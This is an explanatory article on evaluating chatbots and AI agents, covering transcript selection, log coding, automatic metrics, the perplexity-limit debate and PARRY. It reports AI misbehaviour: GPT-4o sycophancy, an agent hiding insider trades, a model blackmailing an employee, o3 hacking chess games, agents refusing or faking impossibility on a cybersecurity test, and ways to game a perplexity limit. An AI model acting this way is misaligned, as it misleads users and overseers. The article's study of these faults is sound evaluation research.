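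How many examples an evaluator needs depends on the claim. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, discuss agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps, for instance by editing files or running other software. To find out whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, an evaluator may need only a few confirmed incidents, and the main risk is overlooking some. Finding out whether a certain habit helps the agent succeed requires comparing runs with and without the habit, and labelling the habit as present when it is absent, or absent when it is present, will distort the answer.

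### When reading beat the statistics

The best argument for reading conversations by hand comes from an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, or too eager to please, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes flattery, as well as replies that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

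OpenAI had tested the update on fixed sets of questions before launch, and the results on behaviour generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The group seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

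The statistics didn't reveal the sycophancy because none of them measured it. OpenAI's pre-launch checks included no test for it, and the A/B test relied on signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, even though users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI had also started using these ratings as a training signal in this update, so the experiment partly measured whether the training had worked rather than whether users were better off. A larger A/B test would have reduced random error without correcting this bias.

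Reading transcripts is good for finding faults that no one has thought to count. The OpenAI staff who tested the model by talking to it could notice something wrong because nobody had told them in advance what to measure. But they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

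Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let its automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. The vibe checks were right in this case, but people remember the episode for that reason, so it is a selected example too. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its account doesn't include how often testers had misgivings about updates that caused no trouble. If they had misgivings about every update, their misgivings contained no information. A company could find out whether misgivings predict trouble by asking testers to write down a verdict before each launch and comparing the verdicts with what happened afterwards.

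OpenAI promised to give spot checks more weight and to block a launch over qualitative concerns even if the A/B test looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks. Once someone reading conversations has noticed a fault, a test can measure how common it is and whether the next version has less of it.

### The argument over anecdotes

Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue against relying on striking conversations. They compare research on scheming, which they define as AI systems "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

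Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs of American Sign Language, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. She may have been combining two words to make a new one, or she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because both were in view. Researchers mostly recorded the feats that impressed them and didn't work out how often such pairs would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, began with the same hopes for a chimpanzee named Nim, but he documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers and counted the signs. Videos showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One "sentence" of 16 signs was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Terrace published his negative results in 1979, and the field lost its funding.

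Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in research on scheming. Most of the papers give percentages, but the discussion often centres on a few compelling transcripts. In one study, a model managing an imaginary share portfolio traded on an inside tip and sometimes hid this from its manager. The researchers called the result an existence proof and said they weren't drawing conclusions about how likely such behaviour was in practice. The caveat is proper, but other people can still cite the study as if it were firmer evidence.

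Percentages can also mislead if the category they measure is too broad. Another team reported that models often cheated at chess by hacking the game. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this supports the claim. The figure for DeepSeek R1 was 8%. But the team also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when such moves may simply be bad ones.

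A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised studies welcomed the paper and agreed with much of it. To show that a model is likely to misbehave, researchers need rates and a comparison condition, because it is easy to get a model to do almost anything by asking. But the researcher argued that one clear demonstration can be good evidence that a model is capable of a sophisticated deception, as long as it couldn't have happened by accident. A single counterexample is also enough in red-teaming, where testers try to make a system fail in order to refute a claim such as "this model always follows its rules".

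The researcher put a well-known blackmail experiment in this last category. A model acting as a company's assistant discovered that an employee was having an affair and threatened to reveal it. Summerfield and colleagues complain that the experimenters closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and acknowledged this in supplementary material. The researcher replied that the team had prominently disclosed the artificial set-up in everything it published about the experiment.

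Summerfield and colleagues anticipated the argument that one transcript can serve as an existence proof. They imagine a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. The player may have cheated or made a mistake, and we would need to see a pattern of such calls to tell which. This is a good reply to anyone who infers a hidden motive from one transcript, but it is less effective against red-teaming. If a tournament's organisers have promised that every line call will be correct, one wrong call breaks that promise, whatever the player intended.

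The two sides agree more than the tone of their dispute suggests. Marius Hobbhahn, an author of several of the criticised studies, and two of the critics, Magda Dubois and Cozmin Ududec, co-wrote a 2026 paper with Kirgis and others. In it, they accept that a few confirmed incidents are enough to answer some safety questions and ask for careful measurement for others.

### Publishing transcripts that readers can check

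Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers report, with each example, how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances. A developer who wants readers to trust a set of transcripts can also let them check how the set was put together.

The developer should first define the population, for example all conversations that customers started in English during March. It should then draw a random sample, using a rule chosen before anyone reads the conversations.

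Researchers often don't report how they chose the examples that people rated. *Better than Random* (Ruan, Pu and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,404 randomly selected papers from three computational linguistics conferences. In 270 of them, people rated only a subset of the data. About 164 of these papers (60.7%) described the subset as a random sample, and the other 106 or so (39.3%) didn't say how it was chosen.

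A researcher can draw several random samples, report only the most flattering, and still truthfully call it random. Ruan and colleagues took 16 collections of machine-written text that people had already rated, including one of chatbot dialogues, and drew five random samples from each. In 14 of the 16, the ranking of the systems that wrote the text depended on the sample. If two systems are equally good and each sample favours one or the other, a researcher who draws five samples has a 97% chance of finding at least one that favours the system they prefer.

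A selection rule that leaves no room for choice prevents the developer from hand-picking transcripts. The developer can number the conversations and have a program pick from them, starting from a value that nobody controls, such as next week's lottery numbers. If the developer announces the rule in advance and publishes the program, anyone with the numbered list can repeat the draw.

Ruan and colleagues propose a more elaborate method. They use automatic measures to predict the quality of each item, sort the items by predicted quality, divide the list into equal sections and take one item from each, avoiding near-duplicates. As people rate the first items, the program updates its predictions for the rest. It identified the best system about 93% of the time. The method may suit a team that has to rank several systems with few ratings. For a developer who wants to publish fifty typical conversations,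 a simple random draw is easier to carry out and explain.

If staff or paid testers held the conversations to produce transcripts, the developer should also report how many they held, how often they regenerated a reply, and what they cut, joined or reworded. Without these details, readers can't correct for selection. The developer should release the whole log where possible and label any hand-picked examples as such.

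*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot, contains examples of such labels. Its first figure is a conversation between one of the researchers and the largest version of BlenderBot. In the caption, the researchers state that the example was "cherry picked" and direct readers to the conversation logs and to "lemon-picked" examples later in the paper. There they print six successful conversations with paid online workers and two with one of the researchers, all labelled "cherry-picked", followed by selected failures, some from the workers' conversations and some that the researchers provoked themselves.

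Readers can work out roughly how selective the six successes are. Workers held 100 conversations with each version of the chatbot, so the six come from a pool of about 100. Roller and colleagues also published the workers' conversations with that version on their project page. These logs don't include the conversations that an author held, so readers can't tell how many attempts the one in the first figure was chosen from.

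Roller and colleagues counted the three-word phrases the chatbot used most across the whole log, and found a fault that was hard to see in any single transcript. "Do you have" occurred 110 times in its 100 conversations, compared with 6 times in the human conversations used for comparison. "Have any hobbies" occurred 34 times, and never in the human ones. A question about hobbies seems friendly in one transcript but repetitive across the whole log. Human raters didn't seem to mind, which Roller and colleagues attribute to the conversations being short and to raters judging each one separately. They also noticed that the chatbot tended to claim the same pets and favourite bands as the user, even in their hand-picked successes.

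An incomplete log is much less useful. Roller and colleagues compared BlenderBot with Google's chatbot Meena and had to use Meena's public logs, which lacked some toxic conversations. They warned that this might have affected the comparison. There are good reasons not to publish abusive text, but leaving it out makes Meena look more pleasant than it was, and nobody can use the public logs to estimate how often it was toxic.

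A developer can limit this damage by stating how many conversations it has withheld. Suppose that N conversations took place, that the developer withheld m of them, and that readers find k faulty ones among the rest. Since anywhere from none to all of the withheld conversations may be faulty,

$$\frac{k}{N}\le \text{share of faulty conversations}\le\frac{k+m}{N}.$$

If 95 out of 100 conversations are public and ten of those are faulty, then between 10% and 15% of all 100 are faulty, depending on the five that were withheld. Readers who don't know how many conversations were withheld can't calculate the upper limit.

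Roller and colleagues also removed some conversations, but by a different rule. They dropped those in which a program had flagged the worker's messages as unsafe. Because the program checked only the worker's messages, this doesn't directly favour good replies, but it does limit the sample to fairly polite users.

Companies often can't publish whole logs because they contain customers' private information. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that companies remove identifying details and give independent evaluators controlled access. They also want developers to release, with similar safeguards, the logs behind the test results they announce with each new model, since the public currently can't check these results. The organisers of some public agent tests, including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun to publish logs along with scores.

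### Reading a large log

Browsing a log of 10,000 conversations until something striking turns up produces another hand-picked set. To avoid this, researchers label pieces of text according to written rules, a method called coding. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes the process and works through an example.

When their agents did unexpectedly badly on a cybersecurity test, the researchers started by reading some of the low-scoring attempts. The agents sometimes refused to carry out a step because it was "too dangerous", or stopped halfway. To see how common this was, the researchers searched the log for words such as "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases but missed refusals that were worded differently.

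They then wrote a coding scheme with four categories: making an earnest attempt, refusing at some point but still making real progress, avoiding the task without openly refusing (indirect refusal), and refusing throughout. When they tried out the scheme, they noticed that some agents gave up and claimed the task was impossible, so they added this to the definition of indirect refusal. Dubois and colleagues recommend including examples of what does and doesn't belong in each category.

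Next, two people code the same random sample without seeing each other's labels. One careful person may be enough for something objective, such as whether a command worked. For qualities such as harmfulness or tone, Dubois and colleagues advise using several people, who ideally don't know what result the researcher expects. If the coders disagree, either one of them made a mistake or the coding scheme is unclear.

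Coders can agree on most conversations even if the coding scheme is useless. If two coders each independently label a random 5% of conversations as faulty, they will still agree on about 90.5% of the sample (0.95² + 0.05²), mostly because both label nearly everything as fine. Researchers therefore use measures that correct for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If the coders revise the scheme after comparing their labels, they should test it on new conversations, because they have adjusted it to fit the old ones.

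Once the scheme works, the coders count. With a simple random sample, the share of faulty conversations in the sample is an estimate of the share in the log. Sometimes it is better to read extra conversations of a rare but important kind. Dubois and colleagues give the example of mental health crises, which might make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations. The coders must then weight each group by its share of the log. Suppose that they read 50 ordinary conversations and find that 10% went badly, and 50 crisis conversations and find that 40% did. In the sample as a whole, 25% went badly, but the estimate for the log is

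$$0.95\times 0.10+0.05\times 0.40=0.115,$$

or 11.5%.

The researcher should choose examples to quote only after that, and should state how often the behavior in each one occurs. For instance, the researcher might report that the chatbot contradicted itself in 12 of 200 randomly drawn conversations and then print the first of the 12 drawn, to avoid the temptation to pick the funniest. The researcher should also specify whether the figure counts conversations or replies. If each conversation has ten replies, a fault that occurs in 6% of conversations, once each, affects only 0.6% of replies. Dubois and colleagues recommend using examples only to communicate a finding and basing conclusions on figures for the whole population.

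Some logs are too long for people to read. According to Transluce, a research organisation, the transcript of a single agent at work can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* describes Docent, its tool for analysing such transcripts, as a way for teams to learn which failures, or which defects in the test itself, explain an agent's results. The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs have built a similar tool, Inspect Scout, which can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel. The institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains that users run "scanners", each of which looks for one thing, such as a refusal or an attempt to use an unavailable tool. A scanner can search for fixed words or give a language model the coding scheme and ask it for a label.

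Researchers need to check a scanner's labels against human labels. In the cybersecurity example, the scanner's labels matched a researcher's on 99% of 400 transcripts. But only one researcher had labeled the transcripts, and the team used the mistakes to improve the scheme, then checked the scanner against the same set again. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a final check on transcripts that were not used to write the scheme.

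To estimate how common a fault is, a reviewer needs to read a random sample of the conversations that a scanner didn't flag, as well as the ones it did. Suppose the scanner flags 200 out of 10,000 conversations, and the reviewer confirms a fault in 160 of them. The reviewer also reads 500 of the remaining 9,800, drawn at random, and finds five faults, which suggests about 98 in all the unflagged conversations. The best estimate is therefore 258 faults, or 2.6% of the log, of which the scanner found only 62%. A reviewer who read only the flagged conversations would underestimate the rate at 1.6%.

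Reading transcripts carefully can also expose flaws in a test. Kirgis and colleagues studied logs from τ-bench Airline, in which agents act as customer-service staff for an airline and a program plays the customer. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine of them, the actions counted as correct were inconsistent with the policy the agents had to follow. The 13 agents had passed an average of 20.8% of the 50 tasks reliably, meaning on all five attempts. On the 25 tasks without errors, the average was 40.0%.

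Selection may have affected this result as well. To build their coding scheme, Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises the average score even if nothing is wrong with them. They checked each task by hand, so the errors are probably real. But because they started from failures, they were less likely to find tasks that were too easy to pass, so the corrected score may be too high.

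They also used the logs to measure how often agents gave in to customers who pushed them to break company policy, which the scores had left out. Thirteen of the sound tasks involve such a customer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, two older models, had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant a refund, credit or upgrade that it should have refused. With only 13 tasks, the exact ratio is uncertain.

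## Comparing replies with held-out human text

Reading and labelling a log takes people days, and they have to start again whenever the chatbot changes. Developers often want a score they can recompute in minutes, so they set aside some real conversations between people before training. They show the chatbot the beginning of each one, hide the next message, and score the chatbot's reply against that message, which they call the reference reply. A program does the scoring and counts every conversation in the set, so nobody can quietly drop the conversations where the chatbot did badly.

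The score measures how well the system's replies match what one person happened to say. Researchers have to compare the score with people's judgements to find out whether it also measures quality, and the results of these comparisons are mixed.

### From demonstrations to shared test sets

Held-out tests became standard in speech and language research partly because funders had stopped trusting demonstrations, as Liberman (2018) recounts in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*. John Pierce, who had managed the teams that invented the transistor, complained that engineers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and he accused them of selling their work with glamour and deceit. When the US government resumed funding the research in the mid-1980s, it designed the programmes to protect against glamour and deceit.

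DARPA, the US military's research agency, provided the money. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a DARPA manager named Charles Wayne enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to create shared speech data, and judged his programme by how well systems did on it. One early collection, TIMIT, has about five hours of speech, with ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, and was already split into separate parts for training and testing.

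Liberman describes an arrangement in which the organisers published the task definition, scoring software and training data at the start but withheld the final test data. NIST, a neutral party, ran the tests, and participants had to explain their methods to one another when they presented their results. Some researchers said it was like being back in first grade. But automatic scoring let them find out immediately whether a change had helped, and people who had objected to two tests a year "began testing themselves every hour". According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the benchmarks that grew out of this consist of a prediction problem, a data set split in two, a metric and a public ranking.

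Testing every hour also reintroduces selection bias. If a team tries 100 equally good versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 2.5 standard errors too high, just as the best of 100 transcripts is about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. To limit this, the organisers gave out "development" data for everyday testing and kept the final test for occasional public evaluations. A developer working alone needs the same split, and should use the final set only once.

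A conversation can continue in many ways, whereas a sentence in speech recognition has more or less one correct transcription. In 2018, Liberman still listed lifelike dialogue with machines as one of the unsolved problems that needed the right metrics.

### Three ways to score a system

Perplexity doesn't require the system to write a reply. The evaluator gives a language model the conversation so far, c, and looks up the probability it assigns to each token of the hidden message, given the tokens before it. For a message of N tokens,

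$$\text{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid c,w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

The average inside the brackets, including the minus sign, is called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gives the four words probabilities of 0.25, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the negative logarithms are 1.39, 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61. These average 1.50, so the perplexity is 4.5. One word given a very low probability can outweigh several good predictions. If the model had given "chocolate" a probability of only 0.0001, the perplexity would have been 30.

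A model can therefore guess right more often and still have a worse perplexity. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that when a model becomes more confident, its accuracy must rise enough to match, or the less accurate model will have the better perplexity. For example, suppose a cautious model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 70%. Its perplexity is 1.69. Another model that answers 90% correctly but is always 99.9% sure has a perplexity of 2.00, about the same as if it had given "yes" and "no" equal probability every time.

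Evaluators can also have the system pick out the true reply from a list, a test called next utterance classification. They mix the reference reply r with K − 1 messages from other conversations, D, and the system gives each candidate a score s. Over M conversations,

$$\text{hits@1/}K=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\!\left[s(c_i,r_i)>\max_{d\in D_i}s(c_i,d)\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the true reply comes first and 0 if it doesn't. A system that puts the true reply first in 130 of 200 conversations, with 20 candidates each, has a hits@1/20 of 0.65. Guessing would get 0.05, or 0.1 with ten candidates, so nobody should compare scores with different K.

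This test can mark a suitable reply as wrong, because replies like "Thanks, that helped!" fit many conversations. If each of the 19 wrong candidates has a 2% chance of being as suitable as the true reply, about a third of the lists contain at least one of them. A system that recognised every suitable reply perfectly and guessed among them would score only 83%. The test can also be too easy. When the wrong candidates come from unrelated conversations, a system may often find the right one just by matching the topic. It also doesn't have to write a reply itself.

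BLEU, a measure from machine translation, is for replies that the system writes itself. It is based on n-grams, which are runs of n words. The evaluator calculates the share of the reply's n-grams that also appear in the reference, counting each one at most as often as the reference contains it:

$$p_n=\frac{\sum_g \min(\text{count}_{\text{reply}}(g),\,\text{count}_{\text{ref}}(g))}{\sum_g \text{count}_{\text{reply}}(g)},\qquad \text{BLEU-}N=b\cdot\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_n\right).$$

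The factor b penalises short replies, which could otherwise score well by including only a few words likely to appear in the reference. It is 1 if the reply is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise exp(1 − length of reference/length of reply). BLEU-2 uses single words and pairs of consecutive words, and BLEU-4 uses runs of up to four words.

### When a good reply scores zero

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which BLEU fails. Someone asks John what he wants to do tonight, and John suggests a film. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot answers, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both replies are sensible, but they share no words, so p₁ is 0/9 and the chatbot's BLEU score is 0.

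Suppose another chatbot had answered, "Nah, I love that stuff, let's do something active." This reply makes little sense, but it shares eight of its nine words and six of its eight word pairs with the reference. Its BLEU-2 score is √(8/9 × 6/8), or 0.82.

To find out how often such things happen, Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a collection of support chats about Ubuntu, a computer operating system. Each conversation had five possible replies: one written by a person, three from different dialogue systems, and one chosen at random from elsewhere in the test data. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how suitable each reply was on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers dropped two volunteers who agreed poorly with the others and correlated the average ratings with several automatic scores. The table gives rank correlations, which are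 1 if two measures put the replies in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Compared with human ratings | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR (also matches synonyms) | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE (longest shared sequence of words) | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word embeddings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other half | about 0.95 | about 0.95 |

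With 100 replies per collection, the true value behind the 0.36 could easily be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.5, and none of the Ubuntu figures for the automatic scores differs clearly from zero. The bottom row shows that the volunteers agreed on what a good reply is once their ratings were averaged, so the low figures can't be put down to human disagreement; the automatic scores didn't reflect most of what the volunteers agreed on.

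Only four replies had a BLEU-4 score above one billionth, because a chatbot's reply almost never shares four words in a row with the reference. BLEU-4 still correlated with the Twitter ratings because the software adds a tiny amount for shorter matches, which makes BLEU-4 a noisy version of BLEU-2.

Word embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, with related words close together, so scores based on them can be high when a reply expresses the reference's meaning in different words. But the scores were also high when a system replied "i'm just so happy for you" to someone on Twitter who wrote that they had never felt sadder. The volunteers rated that reply poorly. Liu and colleagues suspect the embedding scores were high because the reference contained "welcome", which may lie close to "happy".

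Embedding scores also separated newer systems from older ones on both collections, by statistically clear margins. On the Ubuntu chats, however, the scores had no detectable relation to quality. A large test set makes it easier to establish that two systems score differently, but it cannot establish that the scores reflect quality.

The problem is that many different replies are acceptable. Two good translations of a sentence have to mean the same thing, so they usually share words, but a person invited to a film can accept, decline, suggest something else or ask which film. Adding references gives a good reply a better chance of matching one, but Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which BLEU still didn't correlate strongly with people's judgements when there were several references. They expected BLEU to do better where the system has to put a fixed message into words, such as a departure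 time, but had not tested this.

### Perplexity and human judgement

Perplexity penalizes a model less than BLEU does when a message has several plausible replies, because the model can spread its probability over them, while BLEU scores only the one reply that the system wrote. If a model gives yes and no equal probability after an invitation, the human's reply gets half the probability it would have if the model had put everything on the right answer. Over a message of ten tokens, this raises perplexity by about 7%.

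The best evidence for perplexity as a measure of quality comes from Google's chatbot Meena. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. They measured the perplexity of several versions on held-out messages, and had people chat with each version and judge whether each reply was sensible and whether it was specific. Versions with lower perplexity scored better with people, and a linear fit on perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in the human score (R² = 0.93). The researchers wrote that this surprised them because Liu and colleagues had found poor results for BLEU.

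The two studies' results would be compatible even if they had used the same measures. Liu and colleagues compared individual replies, while Adiwardana and colleagues compared averages over at least 700 replies per version. If a measure's errors on single replies are random, they mostly cancel out in an average that large, so a measure that is nearly useless for judging one reply can still rank systems well. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors. For example, Liu and colleagues found that BLEU scores dropped when a reply was much longer or shorter than the reference, although people hardly minded.

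Meena is also evidence against relying on perplexity alone. The version with the best perplexity, 10.2, scored 72% in human evaluation. Adiwardana and colleagues then added a filter and adjusted the decoding, the procedure for choosing words from the model's probabilities. The score rose to 79%, which closed half the gap to the 86% that people scored. Perplexity depends only on the probabilities, so neither change affects it.

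Roller and colleagues, who built BlenderBot in the same year, found a clear counterexample. The version of their chatbot with 9.4 billion parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts in training) had lower perplexity than the one with 2.7 billion, but people found it less engaging. One pair of models doesn't refute the trend among the versions of Meena, but it shows that a developer who chooses between two models by perplexity could pick the less engaging one. Roller and colleagues also found that the same model could seem far better or worse depending on the decoding, and that replies without a minimum length seemed dull.

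Held-out conversations also don't show how a chatbot's mistakes affect the rest of a conversation, because people wrote all the earlier messages it replies to.

### When two perplexities can be compared

Comparing perplexities is safest when one team measures versions of one model that split text into the same tokens, predict the same test messages and choose their words in the same way. The versions of Meena came close to meeting these conditions. Comparisons between systems from different developers usually fail to meet at least one of them.

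Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models assign a reply the same probability, with a total negative logarithm of 20. One model splits the reply into 10 tokens and has a perplexity of e², or 7.4. The other splits it into 15 and has a perplexity of e^1.33, or 3.8. The second looks much better only because the same total is divided by more tokens. Meena's perplexity of 10.2 is for word fragments from a vocabulary of 8,000, so it wouldn't be comparable with the 17 that Vinyals and Le reported for film subtitles even if the text were the same.

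Dividing by something that doesn't depend on the model solves this part of the problem. If the reply has B bytes (roughly, characters),

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{-\sum_i \ln p(w_i\mid c,w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})}{B\,\ln 2}.$$

If the reply in the example is 50 bytes long, both models get 0.58.

Differences in training are harder to correct for. A model trained on film subtitles will predict subtitles well but may be worse than another model at everything its users want. After learning to predict text, assistants are also trained to perform tasks and give answers that people prefer. This further training can make them better to talk to but worse at predicting what an ordinary person would type.

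### Learned metrics and leaked tests

Liu and colleagues suggested training a model on human ratings to predict how people would rate a new reply, given the conversation and the reference. In 2017 several of them built such a model, ADEM, whose scores correlated with human ratings more strongly than BLEU's did, but only moderately. A learned metric can score a reply that accepts an invitation as highly as one that declines it. But because it is trained on ratings of particular systems, it may misjudge a new chatbot whose replies are unlike those in its training data. Training the chatbot to score well on the metric will also train it to exploit the metric's mistakes.

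Liu and colleagues also considered that judging replies might be no easier than writing them, in which case a good automatic judge could not be built before a good chatbot. To some extent that is what happened, since evaluators now commonly use general-purpose language models to rate replies, often without a reference.

Leaked test data is a problem for every kind of held-out test. Developers train language models on text from the internet, where popular test sets are also available. If a test conversation was in the training data, the model may recall the hidden message instead of predicting it. Suppose a model's true perplexity is 17, but it has memorised 5% of the test tokens and gives each a probability of nearly 1. If those tokens were of average difficulty, its log-perplexity falls by 5% and its perplexity falls to 14.8. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether this drop came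 from memorisation or real progress. Memorised replies also raise hits@1/K, and they raise BLEU if the model repeats them.

Developers can search the training data for passages from the test, but they will miss translations and paraphrases. Conversations that are private or took place after the training data was collected are safer. Outsiders can't inspect a private test set, though, so they have to trust the developer's description of it.

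### The argument over perplexity in late 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. He suggested that they agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not train models beyond each limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

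To support the proposal, OpenAI published figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. According to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), OpenAI measured base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been made into assistants, on a fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99, GPT-4 was at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These values correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

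Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's curve and called loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after this first stage of training. But he pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic saw two problems with a limit on loss. Companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

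OpenAI's models show that loss can miss much of a model's improvement. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the same graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Someone judging OpenAI's chatbots by perplexity over those years would have concluded that they had barely improved.

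Within hours, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. OpenAI staff replied that dividing by bytes would easily correct for this. The companies also use different test data. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that readers can therefore compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Even OpenAI's curve may not be consistent, because the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out set is small.

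Companies could also game a limit on how low a model's perplexity may be. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so one such word in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, which would satisfy any limit. An auditor would easily catch that trick, but might miss a subtler one, such as training on text that makes predictions slightly worse. Companies advertising a chatbot would instead want its perplexity to look low. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit as one measure among several, because they think most serious gaming would be noticed and the rules could then be improved.

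In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much perplexity leaves out, using reasoning models with downloadable weights and an index that combines many capability tests. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, index scores rose 52% as fast over time as the scores of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on computer code, web pages or a mixture, so OpenAI's choice of its own code is less worrying than it might seem. The result may not apply to the leading companies' closed models, and the index measures capability, not how good the models are to talk to.

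## Blind rating by people

Perplexity and BLEU depend on how closely a chatbot matches text written by people. To find out whether people think its conversations are good, an evaluator has to ask them. In blind rating, the raters don't know which system produced the text or, in some tests, whether it came from a system or a person. This keeps their opinions of a company, or of machines in general, from affecting the ratings. But the evaluator still chooses the raters, what they read and which question they answer, and any of these choices can change which chatbot wins.

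### Telling a program from a patient

In the early 1970s Kenneth Colby and Franklin Hilf, two psychiatrists at Stanford University, tested PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with paranoia. PARRY classified each sentence from the interviewer as hostile, friendly or neutral. Hostile sentences raised the numbers that represented its fear, anger and mistrust. PARRY picked each reply from prewritten lists, based on these numbers and the topic.

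Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, tested whether experts could tell the program PARRY from a real patient. Eight psychiatrists had each interviewed both by teletype, a typewriter that sends and receives messages, without knowing that one was a program. Colby and Hilf sent pairs of transcripts, one of each kind by the same interviewer, to 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists and asked which was the program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. Colby and Hilf also tried 100 computer scientists, who might be better at recognising a program, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right.

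The judges did about as well as they would have by guessing, but this doesn't prove that PARRY talked like a patient. With only 41 replies, the share of all psychiatrists who could identify the program might be as high as 66.5%, and nobody knows how the 59 who didn't reply would have done. The judges also couldn't question PARRY themselves, and Colby and Hilf wrote that it would fail if experts could. Simulating a patient with paranoia also helped PARRY, because people expect such a patient to be evasive. For example, when an interviewer asked why people stared, PARRY answered, "What about my looks?"

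*How to Use and How Not to Use Turing-Like Tests* (Colby and Hilf, 1973) describes an experiment with a version of PARRY that chose its replies at random. Colby and Hilf sent its transcripts, again paired with those of patients, to 200 psychiatrists. Of the 69 who replied, 34 identified the program correctly. The judges did no better at identifying a program that ignored every question, so their failure to recognise the ordinary PARRY was hardly evidence of its quality.

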